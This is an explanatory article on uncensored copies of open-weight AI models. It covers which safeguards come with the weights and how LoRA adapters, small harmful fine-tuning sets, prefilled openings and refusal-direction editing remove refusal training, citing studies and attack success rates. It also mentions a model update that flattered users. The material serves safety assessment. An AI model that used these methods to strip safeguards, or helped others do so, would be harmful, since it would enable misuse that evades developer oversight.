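# Uncensored copies of AI models: how adapters and guardrail removal defeat built-in safeguards

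## What guardrails are and which of them come with the weights

An uncensored copy of an AI model is an altered version that answers requests its developer trained the original to refuse. Making one requires access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Many developers publish the weights of their models. Anyone may download, run and change these open-weight models, which include DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The download doesn't include the service around the model, and much of what people call a chatbot's guardrails is part of that service.

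### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units and numbers called weights that set how strongly one unit acts on the next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. The largest stage is pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has most of the knowledge the finished model will have but no particular tendency to refuse requests.

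The habit of refusing comes from later training. Developers fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, including refusals. They have people rate its answers and train it towards the ones that score well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also collect prompts that trick the model and train it to refuse them (adversarial training). The results are uneven. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes harmful requests that get through and users who complain that chatbots refuse harmless ones.

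Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests but does not remove what the model learned in pre-training. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between trying to stop a model from acquiring a dangerous capability and training it to resist misuse of a capability it already has. If a developer relies on refusals alone, the knowledge remains in the weights after someone removes the refusals.

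### The safeguards one by one

An AI system such as ChatGPT combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Training builds model-level safeguards into the weights, while the provider runs system-level safeguards around the model. Of the protections Anthropic listed for its hosted model Claude Fable 5 (safety classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring), only the safety training is in the weights.

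| Safeguard | Level | Does a downloaded copy have it? | Who can switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Model | Yes | Nobody, though a holder can supply the missing knowledge |
| Refusal training | Model | Yes | Anyone who holds the weights |
| System prompt | System | No | Whoever runs the model |
| Input and output filters | System | Only if the developer publishes them as well | Whoever runs the model |
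| Monitoring | System | No | Whoever runs the model |
| Account bans | System | No | The provider; a private copy has no accounts |
| Withdrawal | System | No | Nobody can recall a copy |

Training-data filtering is the earliest guardrail. The developer removes harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns from it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability the model never had. However, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* a model without knowledge of biological threats that could still answer questions about them when the user supplied a textbook or paper containing the answer.

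Refusal training also comes with the weights, so someone who runs a model exactly as downloaded will meet the developer's refusals, but anyone who holds the weights can remove them. Tse and colleagues call safety training the only mitigation that continues to apply after release (they treat data filtering separately, as work done before the weights exist), so the remaining risk depends largely on whether it survives further training. Their framework has some credibility here because Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself, co-wrote it. So far, safeguards have survived further training poorly, even those that go beyond refusal. "Unlearning" tries to suppress a dangerous capability in a finished model, and Bengio and colleagues cite research that reversed it with fewer than 100 training examples. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says dozens of examples and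 a few minutes are enough to undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning.

A system prompt is text that the provider places ahead of every conversation to set the model's role and limits. It affects the model only when it is part of the input, so a person who runs a private copy can replace it or leave it out.

Input and output filters are separate programs, often AI classifiers themselves, that check the request before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 sort cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and are designed to block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, which Casper and colleagues consider valuable, though they also call such filters trivial to disable. The person running the model can leave them out without changing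 the weights.

Monitoring means the provider looks for signs of abuse in how people use the service, which requires traffic to pass through the provider's computers. Tse and colleagues note that once the weights run elsewhere, the developer cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Some developers embed identifying marks in the weights, which may help an investigator work out which model a copy came from but do not reveal what its user is doing.

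Account bans rest on monitoring and on knowing who the customer is. A private copy needs no account, so there is nothing to close.

Open and closed models differ most in whether the developer can withdraw them, which is the last resort. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which had over 3 million monthly downloads from the hosting platform Hugging Face when they wrote. OpenAI could not have reversed that release. A platform can take down the files it hosts, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but it cannot remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

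A company that hosts an open-weight model can restore system-level safeguards by adding its own filters and accounts. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that Z.ai can guard its own GLM-5.2 service, but those protections disappear when somebody runs the weights on other hardware. An assessor therefore needs to know more than the model's name, because the same weights can have several layers of protection in one place and none in another.

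### Full model access

Full model access means having the weights and being free to alter them. More limited forms of access include using a model through an app, sending it requests from other software, and paying for a fine-tuning service, which trains the model further on the customer's data while the provider keeps the weights. Customers can use fine-tuning services to weaken a model's refusals, but the provider can still inspect the training data, filter the answers and close the account.

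Full access to a model's weights usually comes from open release, but it can also come from theft. Like someone who downloads an open model, a thief who copied a closed model's weights would get its safety training but none of the provider's outer layers. The stolen model might also be more capable than any that developers have published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and it notes that some developers have made no public commitments on securing their weights. The weaknesses of model-level safeguards would therefore matter for a closed model too if its weights were stolen.

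Someone who has a model's weights may still be unable to run it. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights) is too large to run on home hardware, and calls this a logistics barrier, not a safety property. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor: ordinary users, who change nothing; skilled developers with a single machine and public tools; professional teams; and well-resourced actors comparable to a model's developer. The interaction between these groups matters most in their account. A professional team can remove a model's guardrails and publish the result, which an ordinary user then only needs to download.

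### Altering a model and jailbreaking it

Anthropic defines a jailbreak as an unusual way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. The user might disguise a request or break it into innocent-looking pieces. This doesn't change the weights, so the next user gets the same model as before. Jailbreaks work on both open and closed models. Bengio and colleagues reported in late 2025 that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. On a hosted service, though, the attacker also has to get past the filters, the provider may notice, and the developer can train the next version to resist the same trick.

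Altering the model, which researchers call tampering, is done once and lasts. Afterwards, anyone who receives the altered file can get the same result with a plainly worded request. A developer that tests an open-weight model only by sending it prompts finds what Tse and colleagues call the lower bound of its worst-case behaviour. To get nearer the upper bound, the developer also has to tamper with the model.

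### Adapters and refusal removal

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. Training only the added weights takes far less computing than retraining the whole model. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. Most uses are ordinary, such as fitting a model to legal drafting or to a language that its developer neglected. The same technique can train a model to answer requests it used to refuse. The adapter's maker can share it as a separate file or merge it into the original weights and share the whole model. Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can also weaken refusals by accident.

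Refusal removal, often called abliteration (a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration"), edits a model's weights to disable its internal refusal signal. *Guardrails Under Test* notes that the edit needs no training data, that several methods exist, and that larger models are harder to edit. The edited model can perform measurably worse than the original and behave differently in other ways. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the work used to require a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that anybody with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it.

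Either route can produce an uncensored copy, and some people want one for legitimate reasons. Schwartz mentions cybersecurity research and catching bad actors. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, says police may use altered models to simulate terrorist attacks.

### What studies measure

Studies of altered models report some combination of three measures. Refusal is the share of harmful test requests the model declines. Harmful compliance is the share for which it provides the requested content. When measured under a given attack, this share is called the attack success rate. Retained ability is how well the altered copy does on tests of knowledge, reasoning or coding compared with the original.

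A model's response can include a refusal and still provide what the user asked for. *Guardrails Under Test* reports the results of a self-funded pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorist activity. The models refused fully in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent they opened with a refusal or warning and then supplied the content anyway, which the article calls hedged compliance. A scorer that only looked for refusal language would have counted those answers as safe. With the technical content of the requests unchanged, compliance rose from 17 percent when the user declared a harmful purpose to 42 percent when the user claimed to be a researcher. Because wording can affect compliance this much, refusal rates from studies with different prompts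 are hard to compare.

Refusals also make a model's abilities harder to measure. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit SaferAI could not finish testing Claude Opus 4.7 on an offensive-cyber benchmark because the model refused so consistently. A low score on a dangerous task may reflect refusals rather than inability, in which case a copy with its guardrails removed might be able to do the task.

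A low refusal rate does not prove that a model is dangerous. The pilot included two models whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests, but those figures measure only compliance. A small model that answered every question about weapons chemistry with confident nonsense would score just as badly without helping anyone build a weapon. The danger depends on uplift, the difference between what the model provides and what a person could have found without it. Tech Against Terrorism estimated uplift by running equivalent web searches automatically, collecting what a competent person would have found in a comparable time, and grading the difference between those results and the models' answers. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive topics, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public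 sources, and nine gave some that were technically accurate and usable.

Uplift also changes as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have helped an attacker greatly. The same behaviour today provides no uplift, because every scanner detects the flaw. Low refusal does matter in a model like GLM-5.2, which, as released, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set and was only a few months behind leading closed models in its ability on such tasks.

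Some people doubt that information is the right measure of a model's danger. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that for a person drifting towards violence, the harm may build up over a long exchange as the model settles a doubt or treats the plan as a serious project. Hunter told NPR about altered models that respond to a bomb plot with bubbly enthusiasm, and worried about what that does to someone with no other company. A model needs very little technical ability to encourage someone this way, so a copy that scores poorly on every test of dangerous knowledge could still do harm.

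## Why a small change can undo refusal training

A layer of a language model takes in a list of numbers, x, and multiplies it by a grid of weights, the matrix W, to produce another list, h. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), who introduced the method in *LoRA*, left W alone and trained only the two thin matrices, A and B, whose output the layer adds to its own:

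h = Wx + BAx

Matrix A reduces the input to a short list of r numbers, where r is the adapter's rank, and matrix B expands that list back to full size. B starts as all zeros, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

Suppose W is 8,192 by 8,192, so it has 67,108,864 weights. At rank 16, A is 16 by 8,192 and B is 8,192 by 16. Each has 131,072 numbers, and together they have 262,144, or 0.39 percent as many as W. Their product, BA, is the same size as W and can change every entry in it, but what it adds to the layer's output is always a combination of the same 16 patterns.

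Hu and colleagues expected this restriction to matter little because they thought even a complex model needs only a simple change to learn a new task. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, a rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried, such as turning questions into database queries. At a rank of four, the file they needed to store for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

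A separate adapter file does nothing without the original weights, and its user can detach it or swap it for another. To merge an adapter, someone computes W + BA once and replaces the original weights W with the result. The merged matrix has the same number of entries and runs at the same speed, so you can't identify a merged copy by its size or speed. Anyone who still has A and B can subtract BA to recover W.

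The 0.39 percent measures how compact the change is, not how hard it is to find. An adapter for legal drafting can be the same size as one that makes a model answer harmful requests. A small adapter can undo refusal training only if a simple change can reverse refusal. Researchers have looked for evidence of that in the wording of replies, the weights, and the signals that pass between a model's layers.

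### The first words of a reply

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Safety-trained models refuse in stock phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1 percent of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". For a version of Google's Gemma, 96.7 percent began with "I am unable".

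To test how much depended on those openings, the researchers took the base models, which had no refusal training, and began each reply with a refusal phrase. Without the phrase, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When its replies began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent. For Gemma's base model, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. The base models had learned in pre-training that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Refusal training could therefore get most of its effect by changing only the opening.

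Safety training seems to mainly affect the first few tokens of a model's answer. Qi and colleagues gave the base model and the safety-trained model the same harmful request and the same partly written harmful answer, then compared the probabilities the two models assigned to the next token. They measured the gap with Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The gap was much larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

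A little arithmetic shows why this leaves a model exposed. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(whole answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. Suppose that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001, while the probability of the rest, given the first token, stays at 0.9. The whole answer now has a probability of 0.0009, but if anything else supplies the first token, the rest follows with a probability of 0.9. These numbers are invented, but the real models behaved similarly. When the researchers filled in the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42 percent of cases, rising to 57 percent when they filled in forty.

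Changing the weights exposes the same weakness. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on 100 harmful examples and tracked the effect token by token. The model's errors on the training answers were largest at the first few tokens, where refusal training had changed its behavior most, so those tokens also led to the largest corrections. Attack success rose from 1.5 percent to 76.4 percent after four rounds of adjustment and to 87.9 percent after six.

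The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the model's first five tokens. Attacks succeeded 4.6 percent of the time with the penalty and 88.9 percent without it. Gemma gave a similar result, with 1.9 and 81.6 percent. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the researchers manipulated the early tokens instead of only measuring them. As a defence, the penalty suits a company that sells fine-tuning and controls the training, but someone who holds the weights can train without it.

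Safety training concentrates on the opening of a response partly because of its examples. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write model answers don't naturally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening that the training could penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument. Once a refusal has begun, its later words already follow from the earlier ones, so there is little left to correct and nearly all of the learning signal falls on the first few words.

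A model can be trained to refuse even after its answer has started harmfully. Qi and colleagues did this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on artificial examples of harmful answers that turn into refusals. With five harmful tokens filled in, attack success fell from 42.1 to 2.8 percent, while the model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell by about two points. Later methods also affect text further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between the 20th and 100th tokens. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models that reason before answering, reports a change that lasts through the reasoning and the final answer.

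In this research, "deep" refers to how far into the reply the refusal training reaches, not how hard it is to remove. The deepened Llama model kept its refusals better than the original after fine-tuning on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data still undid its refusal training, though attacks often succeeded less frequently than on the original model.

### A small share of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each weight in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models contributed to refusing harmful requests and to ordinary tasks. About 3 percent of the weights mattered for refusal and little else. They also divided each weight matrix into independent components of the kind that LoRA adds, and found that about 2.5 percent of these were specific to safety. Removing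 those components is a low-rank change, so it could be packaged as a LoRA adapter.

Removing the safety-specific weights raised attack success above 90 percent while average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the intact model. An accuracy of 0.5 is a weak standard because guessing would score about 0.38, given that three of the tests offer two choices and the other three usually offer four. The scoring also counted any reply without refusal phrases as a successful attack, so gibberish from a damaged model would have counted too. The analysis of components produced a more convincing result, in which one small removal raised attack success under ordinary prompting to 71 percent and left accuracy at 0.58.

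Refusal and ability were only partly separate. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for safety, including those that also served ordinary tasks, accuracy dropped to about 0.35, which is no better than guessing. Much of what a model uses to refuse is evidently also used for other tasks.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) added safety to models instead of removing it. The researchers had two versions of each model, one with further safety training and one without. While the less safe version was running, they replaced the activity of about 20,000 of its neurons (its basic processing units) with activity from the safer version. These neurons made up between 2.9 and 5.7 percent of the total, depending on the model, but replacing their activity recovered more than 90 percent of the safer version's performance. Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons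 recovered significantly less.

Two later papers cast doubt on the idea that refusal is stored in a particular few percent of a model's weights. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that the parts of the weights that strongly affect safety also strongly affect usefulness. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) tested whether different sets of safety examples lead to the same weights, and concluded that safety is unlikely to occupy any consistently identifiable region. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because changing a few percent of the weights can be enough to break refusal even if changing a different few percent would also work, or if refusal isn't stored in those weights.

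Wei and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning undoes refusal by overwriting the safety weights. They locked those weights and fine-tuned the model on harmless instructions. With 50 examples, attack success was 91 percent both when nothing was locked and when 48 percent of all the model's weights were. Locking 67 percent lowered it only to 85 percent. Locking helped noticeably only when the training set had ten examples. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways around the old safety mechanism. So the small number of safety-specific weights helps explain why deleting them removes refusal, but it can't be the main reason adapters remove it.

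### An internal signal for refusal

As text passes through a model, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A "direction" is a pattern across that list that can be strong, weak or absent. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. When they suppressed it, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, which is the effect that refusal removal exploits. When they added it, the model refused harmless ones. Because the effect ran both ways and recurred across model families, it is unlikely to be a coincidence or the result of general damage to the model.

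Surprisingly, refusals on subjects as different as fraud and weapons depend on one shared signal. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces this to the stock phrases used in refusals. If nearly every refusal in the training data begins with the same word, each example shifts the model's activations in roughly the same direction, and these shifts add up to one dominant pattern.

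Labunets measures the concentration with a quantity called stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which a set of changes is spread. For the first words of the training refusals it has a simple formula:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the commonest first token)

The stable rank is 1 if all refusals begin with "I" and 16 if they are divided equally among 16 openings. In the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 that Labunets studied, the internal changes associated with refusal had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3.

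Labunets then trained copies of the model to refuse harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with between one and 16 different openings, and compared the copies once each refused about 60 percent of the time. With more varied openings, the refusal signal was spread more widely, and suppressing a single direction reduced refusals less. The experiment covered one very small model and did not test attacks on several directions at once, and Labunets doubts that varied phrasing would be a complete defence. Still, the results link the refusal signal to the shallow openings that Qi and colleagues described, and suggest the signal is narrow because of how developers write their training data.

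Later work has also revised the idea of a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found families of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in all the models it tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Any two directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening or weakening any of them had much the same effect, raising or lowering refusals of every kind. The paper's explanation is that all the kinds share a core of refusal features, while other features shape the style of each.

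"A single direction" therefore oversimplifies how models represent refusal. It more accurately describes how they can be made to stop refusing, since one shared core is enough to make the behaviour vulnerable. Five dimensions is also still very few, given that the activations of even Labunets's small model have 2,048.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

The evidence favours the view that a model that stops refusing can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but no longer acts on the distinction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identified one internal direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. To compare their effects, the researchers added a question to harmless requests asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the model normally answered no. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes. Strengthening the refusal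 direction generally left it at no, even though doing so makes models refuse ordinary requests.

In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers suggested that the refusal direction mostly leads the model to produce refusal words, which may be shallower than a decision to decline. This fits the findings on stock openings.

Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal signal for harmfulness. A detector built from that signal caught 75 percent of persuasively phrased harmful requests in one model, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety filter, caught 17.8 percent. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of harm become clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. An uncensored copy may therefore contain a fairly good detector of the harmful requests it answers. A company hosting the copy could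 use it, but a private user has no reason to.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracked how moral representation and refusal developed during the training of OLMo 3, whose developer publishes intermediate versions. The model's representation of moral content was almost complete by the end of pre-training, with a similarity of 0.999 to its final pre-trained form (1 means identical). Later training shifted it once, after which it stayed stable. The base model had only a weak precursor of the refusal signal, with a similarity of 0.155 to the final version. Suppressing the final signal cut refusals from 25 percent to zero and hardly affected the model's moral judgements, which scored 0.73 against 0.75. The starting rate of 25 percent is low, so this was not a demanding test of removal, but the stability of the moral judgements is informative.

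Reblitz-Richardson also found that refusal in OLMo 3 depended on a narrow cue for harm and made little use of the broader moral content available to the model. The paper leaves open whether connecting refusal to more of what the model has learned would make it sturdier. The evidence from Llama models is discouraging. The paper found that refusal in Llama 3.1 did draw on broad moral content, but *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* still found directions controlling refusal in the closely related Llama 3.

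### How far the inference goes

The studies suggest that pre-training gives a model the ability to produce a harmful answer and most of what it needs to recognise the request as harmful, and that refusal training links this recognition to a stock refusal. If so, an adapter or an edit only has to break or bypass that link. It does not have to teach the model anything new, so the change can be small and leave the model's other abilities intact. This would also explain the low cost of adapter attacks.

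Most of the detailed evidence comes from small models, many several generations old. Arditi and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, but the work on first tokens and safety weights used models of 7 to 13 billion. Models that reason at length before answering may also work somewhat differently. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Reblitz-Richardson found that the written reasoning could sway whether the model refused or complied.

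The studies don't establish that every safeguard in the weights must be easy to remove. They examined models trained to refuse requests made in prompts, and nothing in that training rewarded a model for staying safe after someone changed its weights. Some of the weaknesses also depended on the training data. Training on examples with refusals further into the reply made the model's refusals reach further too, and the refusal signal was more spread out when the examples' phrasing varied.

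Repairing those weaknesses has not been enough. Harmful fine-tuning still broke the deepened Llama model's safeguards, and locking the safety weights did not preserve safeguards either. Both results suggest a more basic cause than shallowness or sparsity, namely that the harmful answer is still in the model and anyone with the weights can train a new way to reach it. An assessor should therefore not treat a developer's results showing "deep" alignment as evidence that a safeguard resists tampering.

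A sturdier safeguard would have to address that more basic cause. Tamper-resistant training tries to make refusal hard to train away. Leaving dangerous material out of pre-training tries to ensure that the model has no dangerous knowledge to release. The findings on refusal are especially weak evidence against the second approach, because restoring missing knowledge is a different task from releasing knowledge the model already has. A rank-16 adapter can switch a behaviour on or off, but it may not be able to hold extensive technical knowledge, and Hu and colleagues expected harder tasks to need more trainable parameters. Only experiments can show how many more an attacker would need.

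## Experiments with adapters and other fine-tuning

In 2023 the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat was the most capable open-weight model available. Meta's paper on it described the safety training and adversarial testing at length but did not discuss what would happen if someone removed that training by fine-tuning. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) tried to remove it by training LoRA adapters for the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. They used a single GPU, the type of chip that most AI models run on. Renting the GPU and generating the training data cost less than $200.

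The researchers gave the adapted 70B model two sets of harmful requests. It refused 5 of the 520 instructions in AdvBench, a published set. The researchers thought AdvBench had significant limitations, so they wrote 783 more questions in seven categories of misuse. The original model refused 744 of these, or 95 percent, and the adapted model refused 5. It refused no more than two in any category, so the adapter had overridden the original safety training on all seven subjects. They also asked 103 questions about copyright, which the adapter's training data had not covered. With these included, the adapted model refused 1.9 percent of all 886 questions, which implies about 12 refusals on copyright. The adapter's effect had mostly generalised to copyright, but it was weaker there.

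The researchers tried the same simple jailbreak on the original and adapted Llama models. The original models still refused 35 to 55 percent of the AdvBench instructions, while the adapted 7B and 70B models refused none.

The 70B model's general ability did not suffer. Its score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, which tests common sense. These tests would have caught broad damage to the model, but they don't show whether its harmful answers were accurate. The refusal tests don't show this either, because they mostly counted stock refusal phrases, although a person also read every response in the second set. The study established that one person with a small budget could remove refusal from a leading open model and keep the model working, but it did not measure uplift.

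### How few examples it takes

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) adjusted all of a model's weights instead of training an adapter, and tested how small the training set could be. They fine-tuned eight models from five organisations, none larger than 13 billion parameters, on 100 harmful examples, which took about an hour of GPU time. They then asked 200 questions from three categories absent from the training data. The original models answered between 0 and 25.5 percent of such questions, and the altered models answered between 98 and 99.5 percent.

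Training on 50 examples raised the share of questions the 13B Llama model answered from zero to 93 percent, and 100 examples raised it to 99.5 percent. Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make the model safe. Average scores on six tests of ability changed by a point or less in seven of the eight models, and the eighth improved by 2.6 points. The training data was entirely in English, but the altered Llama model also answered 98.5 percent of the questions in Chinese and 92.5 percent in French. A hundred English examples cannot have taught it to explain malware in French, so this is good evidence that the training released abilities the model already had.

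Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) weakened safeguards with even fewer examples in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They had GPT-4 grade answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and counted only those that scored 5. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten harmful examples raised its rate of such answers from 0.3 to 50 percent, and 50 examples raised it to about 80 percent. The researchers also paid OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through its public service. Ten examples, costing less than 20 cents, raised that model's rate from 1.8 to 88.8 percent.

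With 100 examples, the two studies report 98.5 and 80 percent for the same Llama model. The figures probably differ at least partly because Yang and colleagues counted every answer that broke the rules, including mild ones.

### Newer models

The newer open models tested so far are no harder to alter than earlier ones, although developers have changed their safety training a good deal since 2023. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks on 21 newer models, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3. An automated search tried 40 versions of each attack and kept the most harmful copy that had lost no more than a tenth of its score on a difficult knowledge test. Harmfulness was measured with StrongREJECT, which gives a score from 0 to 1 based on whether a model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that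 worked best on it.

LoRA adapters trained on harmful data scored 0.81 on average and full fine-tuning scored 0.82, so an attacker loses almost nothing by using LoRA, which needs less compute. Larger models were no safer. The same kind of LoRA attack scored 0.83 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model and 0.93 on the 70-billion-parameter one. The largest open-weight models are much bigger than this, so the result may not hold for them.

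When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit on lost ability, the search produced a copy of Qwen3-8B that looked very harmful but whose score on the knowledge test had dropped from 59 to 18 percent. Such a copy would probably be little help to an attacker.

The developers' own post-training had no consistent effect on how harmful the models were after tampering. Post-trained Qwen3 models were slightly less harmful than their base models, while post-trained Llama 3 models were slightly more harmful, apparently because they gave better answers.

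### DeepSeek R1 and the closed models

In early 2025 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, compared open-weight models with the fine-tuning services that closed-model developers sell. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of DeepSeek's R1 and the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers fine-tune: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. They used the 70-billion-parameter "distilled" R1, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, rather than the full 671-billion-parameter R1.

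Before fine-tuning, all four models refused nearly every test request, and none scored above 6 percent for harmfulness on StrongREJECT. Afterwards, all four scored above 80 percent and rarely refused. R1's habit of writing out its reasoning before it answers did not protect it in these tests, though it might have helped the model recognize dangerous requests.

One altered copy of R1 scored even higher, at 93 percent, with refusals down to 1.7 percent. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that the quality had dropped significantly. The automated grader had missed both problems. They reported a lower-scoring copy whose answers they had checked by hand. Other studies that rely on automated grading may report similarly inflated scores.

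*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), FAR.AI's fuller paper, extended the tests to newer closed models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. An average fine-tuning job on a closed model cost $50 and took 1.5 to 4 hours, while a job on a small open model took about 15 minutes on a data-centre GPU. As in 2023, ten harmful examples could be enough to remove refusal almost entirely, and in several cases the newer closed models were more vulnerable than the older ones. Three of the four OpenAI models tested for general knowledge scored about the same after fine-tuning.

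OpenAI and Amazon, whose Bedrock service offered the Claude model, screened customers' training data, which limited how much harmful material the researchers could include. Google's Vertex AI did not, so the researchers could estimate the effect of screening by training Google's models with and without the same limit. Removing the limit raised harmfulness by around 50 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but by only 10 to 20 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already close to the maximum with the limit in place.

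Qi and colleagues had already found gaps in the screening of fine-tuning data. Three automated tools flagged between 4 and 27 percent of their openly harmful examples, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted all of them. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged every one, so better screening was clearly possible. But the researchers also wrote ten examples with no explicitly harmful content. None of the tools, including GPT-4, flagged these, yet fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from zero to 87.3 percent.

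Judged by outcome alone, the screened services did little better than open weights, but OpenAI still controlled the altered GPT-4o, whereas DeepSeek did not control downloaded copies of R1. The February report says that a simple filter on the models' outputs would have stopped the attacks on the closed models, and criticises the developers for not having one. It also warns that no known method guarantees safety against more sophisticated attacks. These findings describe the services in the first half of 2025, and providers can tighten their safeguards at any time.

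### When harmless training weakens refusal

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal when nobody intends it to. Qi and colleagues trained models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. After one pass through Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent. The effect is real but smaller than that of deliberate removal in the same models:

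| Model | Study | Measure | After harmless data | After harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qi and colleagues | Requests answered with maximum harm | 31.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qi and colleagues | Requests answered with maximum harm | 16.1% | 80.0% |
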